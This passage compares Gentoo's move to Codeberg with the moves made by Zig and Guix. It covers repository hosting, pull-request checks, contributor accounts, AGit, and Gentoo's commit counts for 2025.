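Zig had to change its official repository, and Guix had to give every user's machine a new address for updates. Gentoo did neither, because its official code was already on its own servers. It also didn't have many GitHub issues to leave behind, and it checked pull requests with its own script instead of GitHub workflows.

Gentoo still faced some of the same difficulties. Like Guix, it started using Codeberg before its automated checks worked there. Its developers needed new accounts, and its contributors had to learn AGit. It is too early to measure the effect on contributions, and simply comparing yearly totals would be misleading because Gentoo's commits were already falling before anyone could send a pull request through the new mirror. They fell by about 9% in 2025, from 123,942 the year before, according to the review reprinted by Slashdot.
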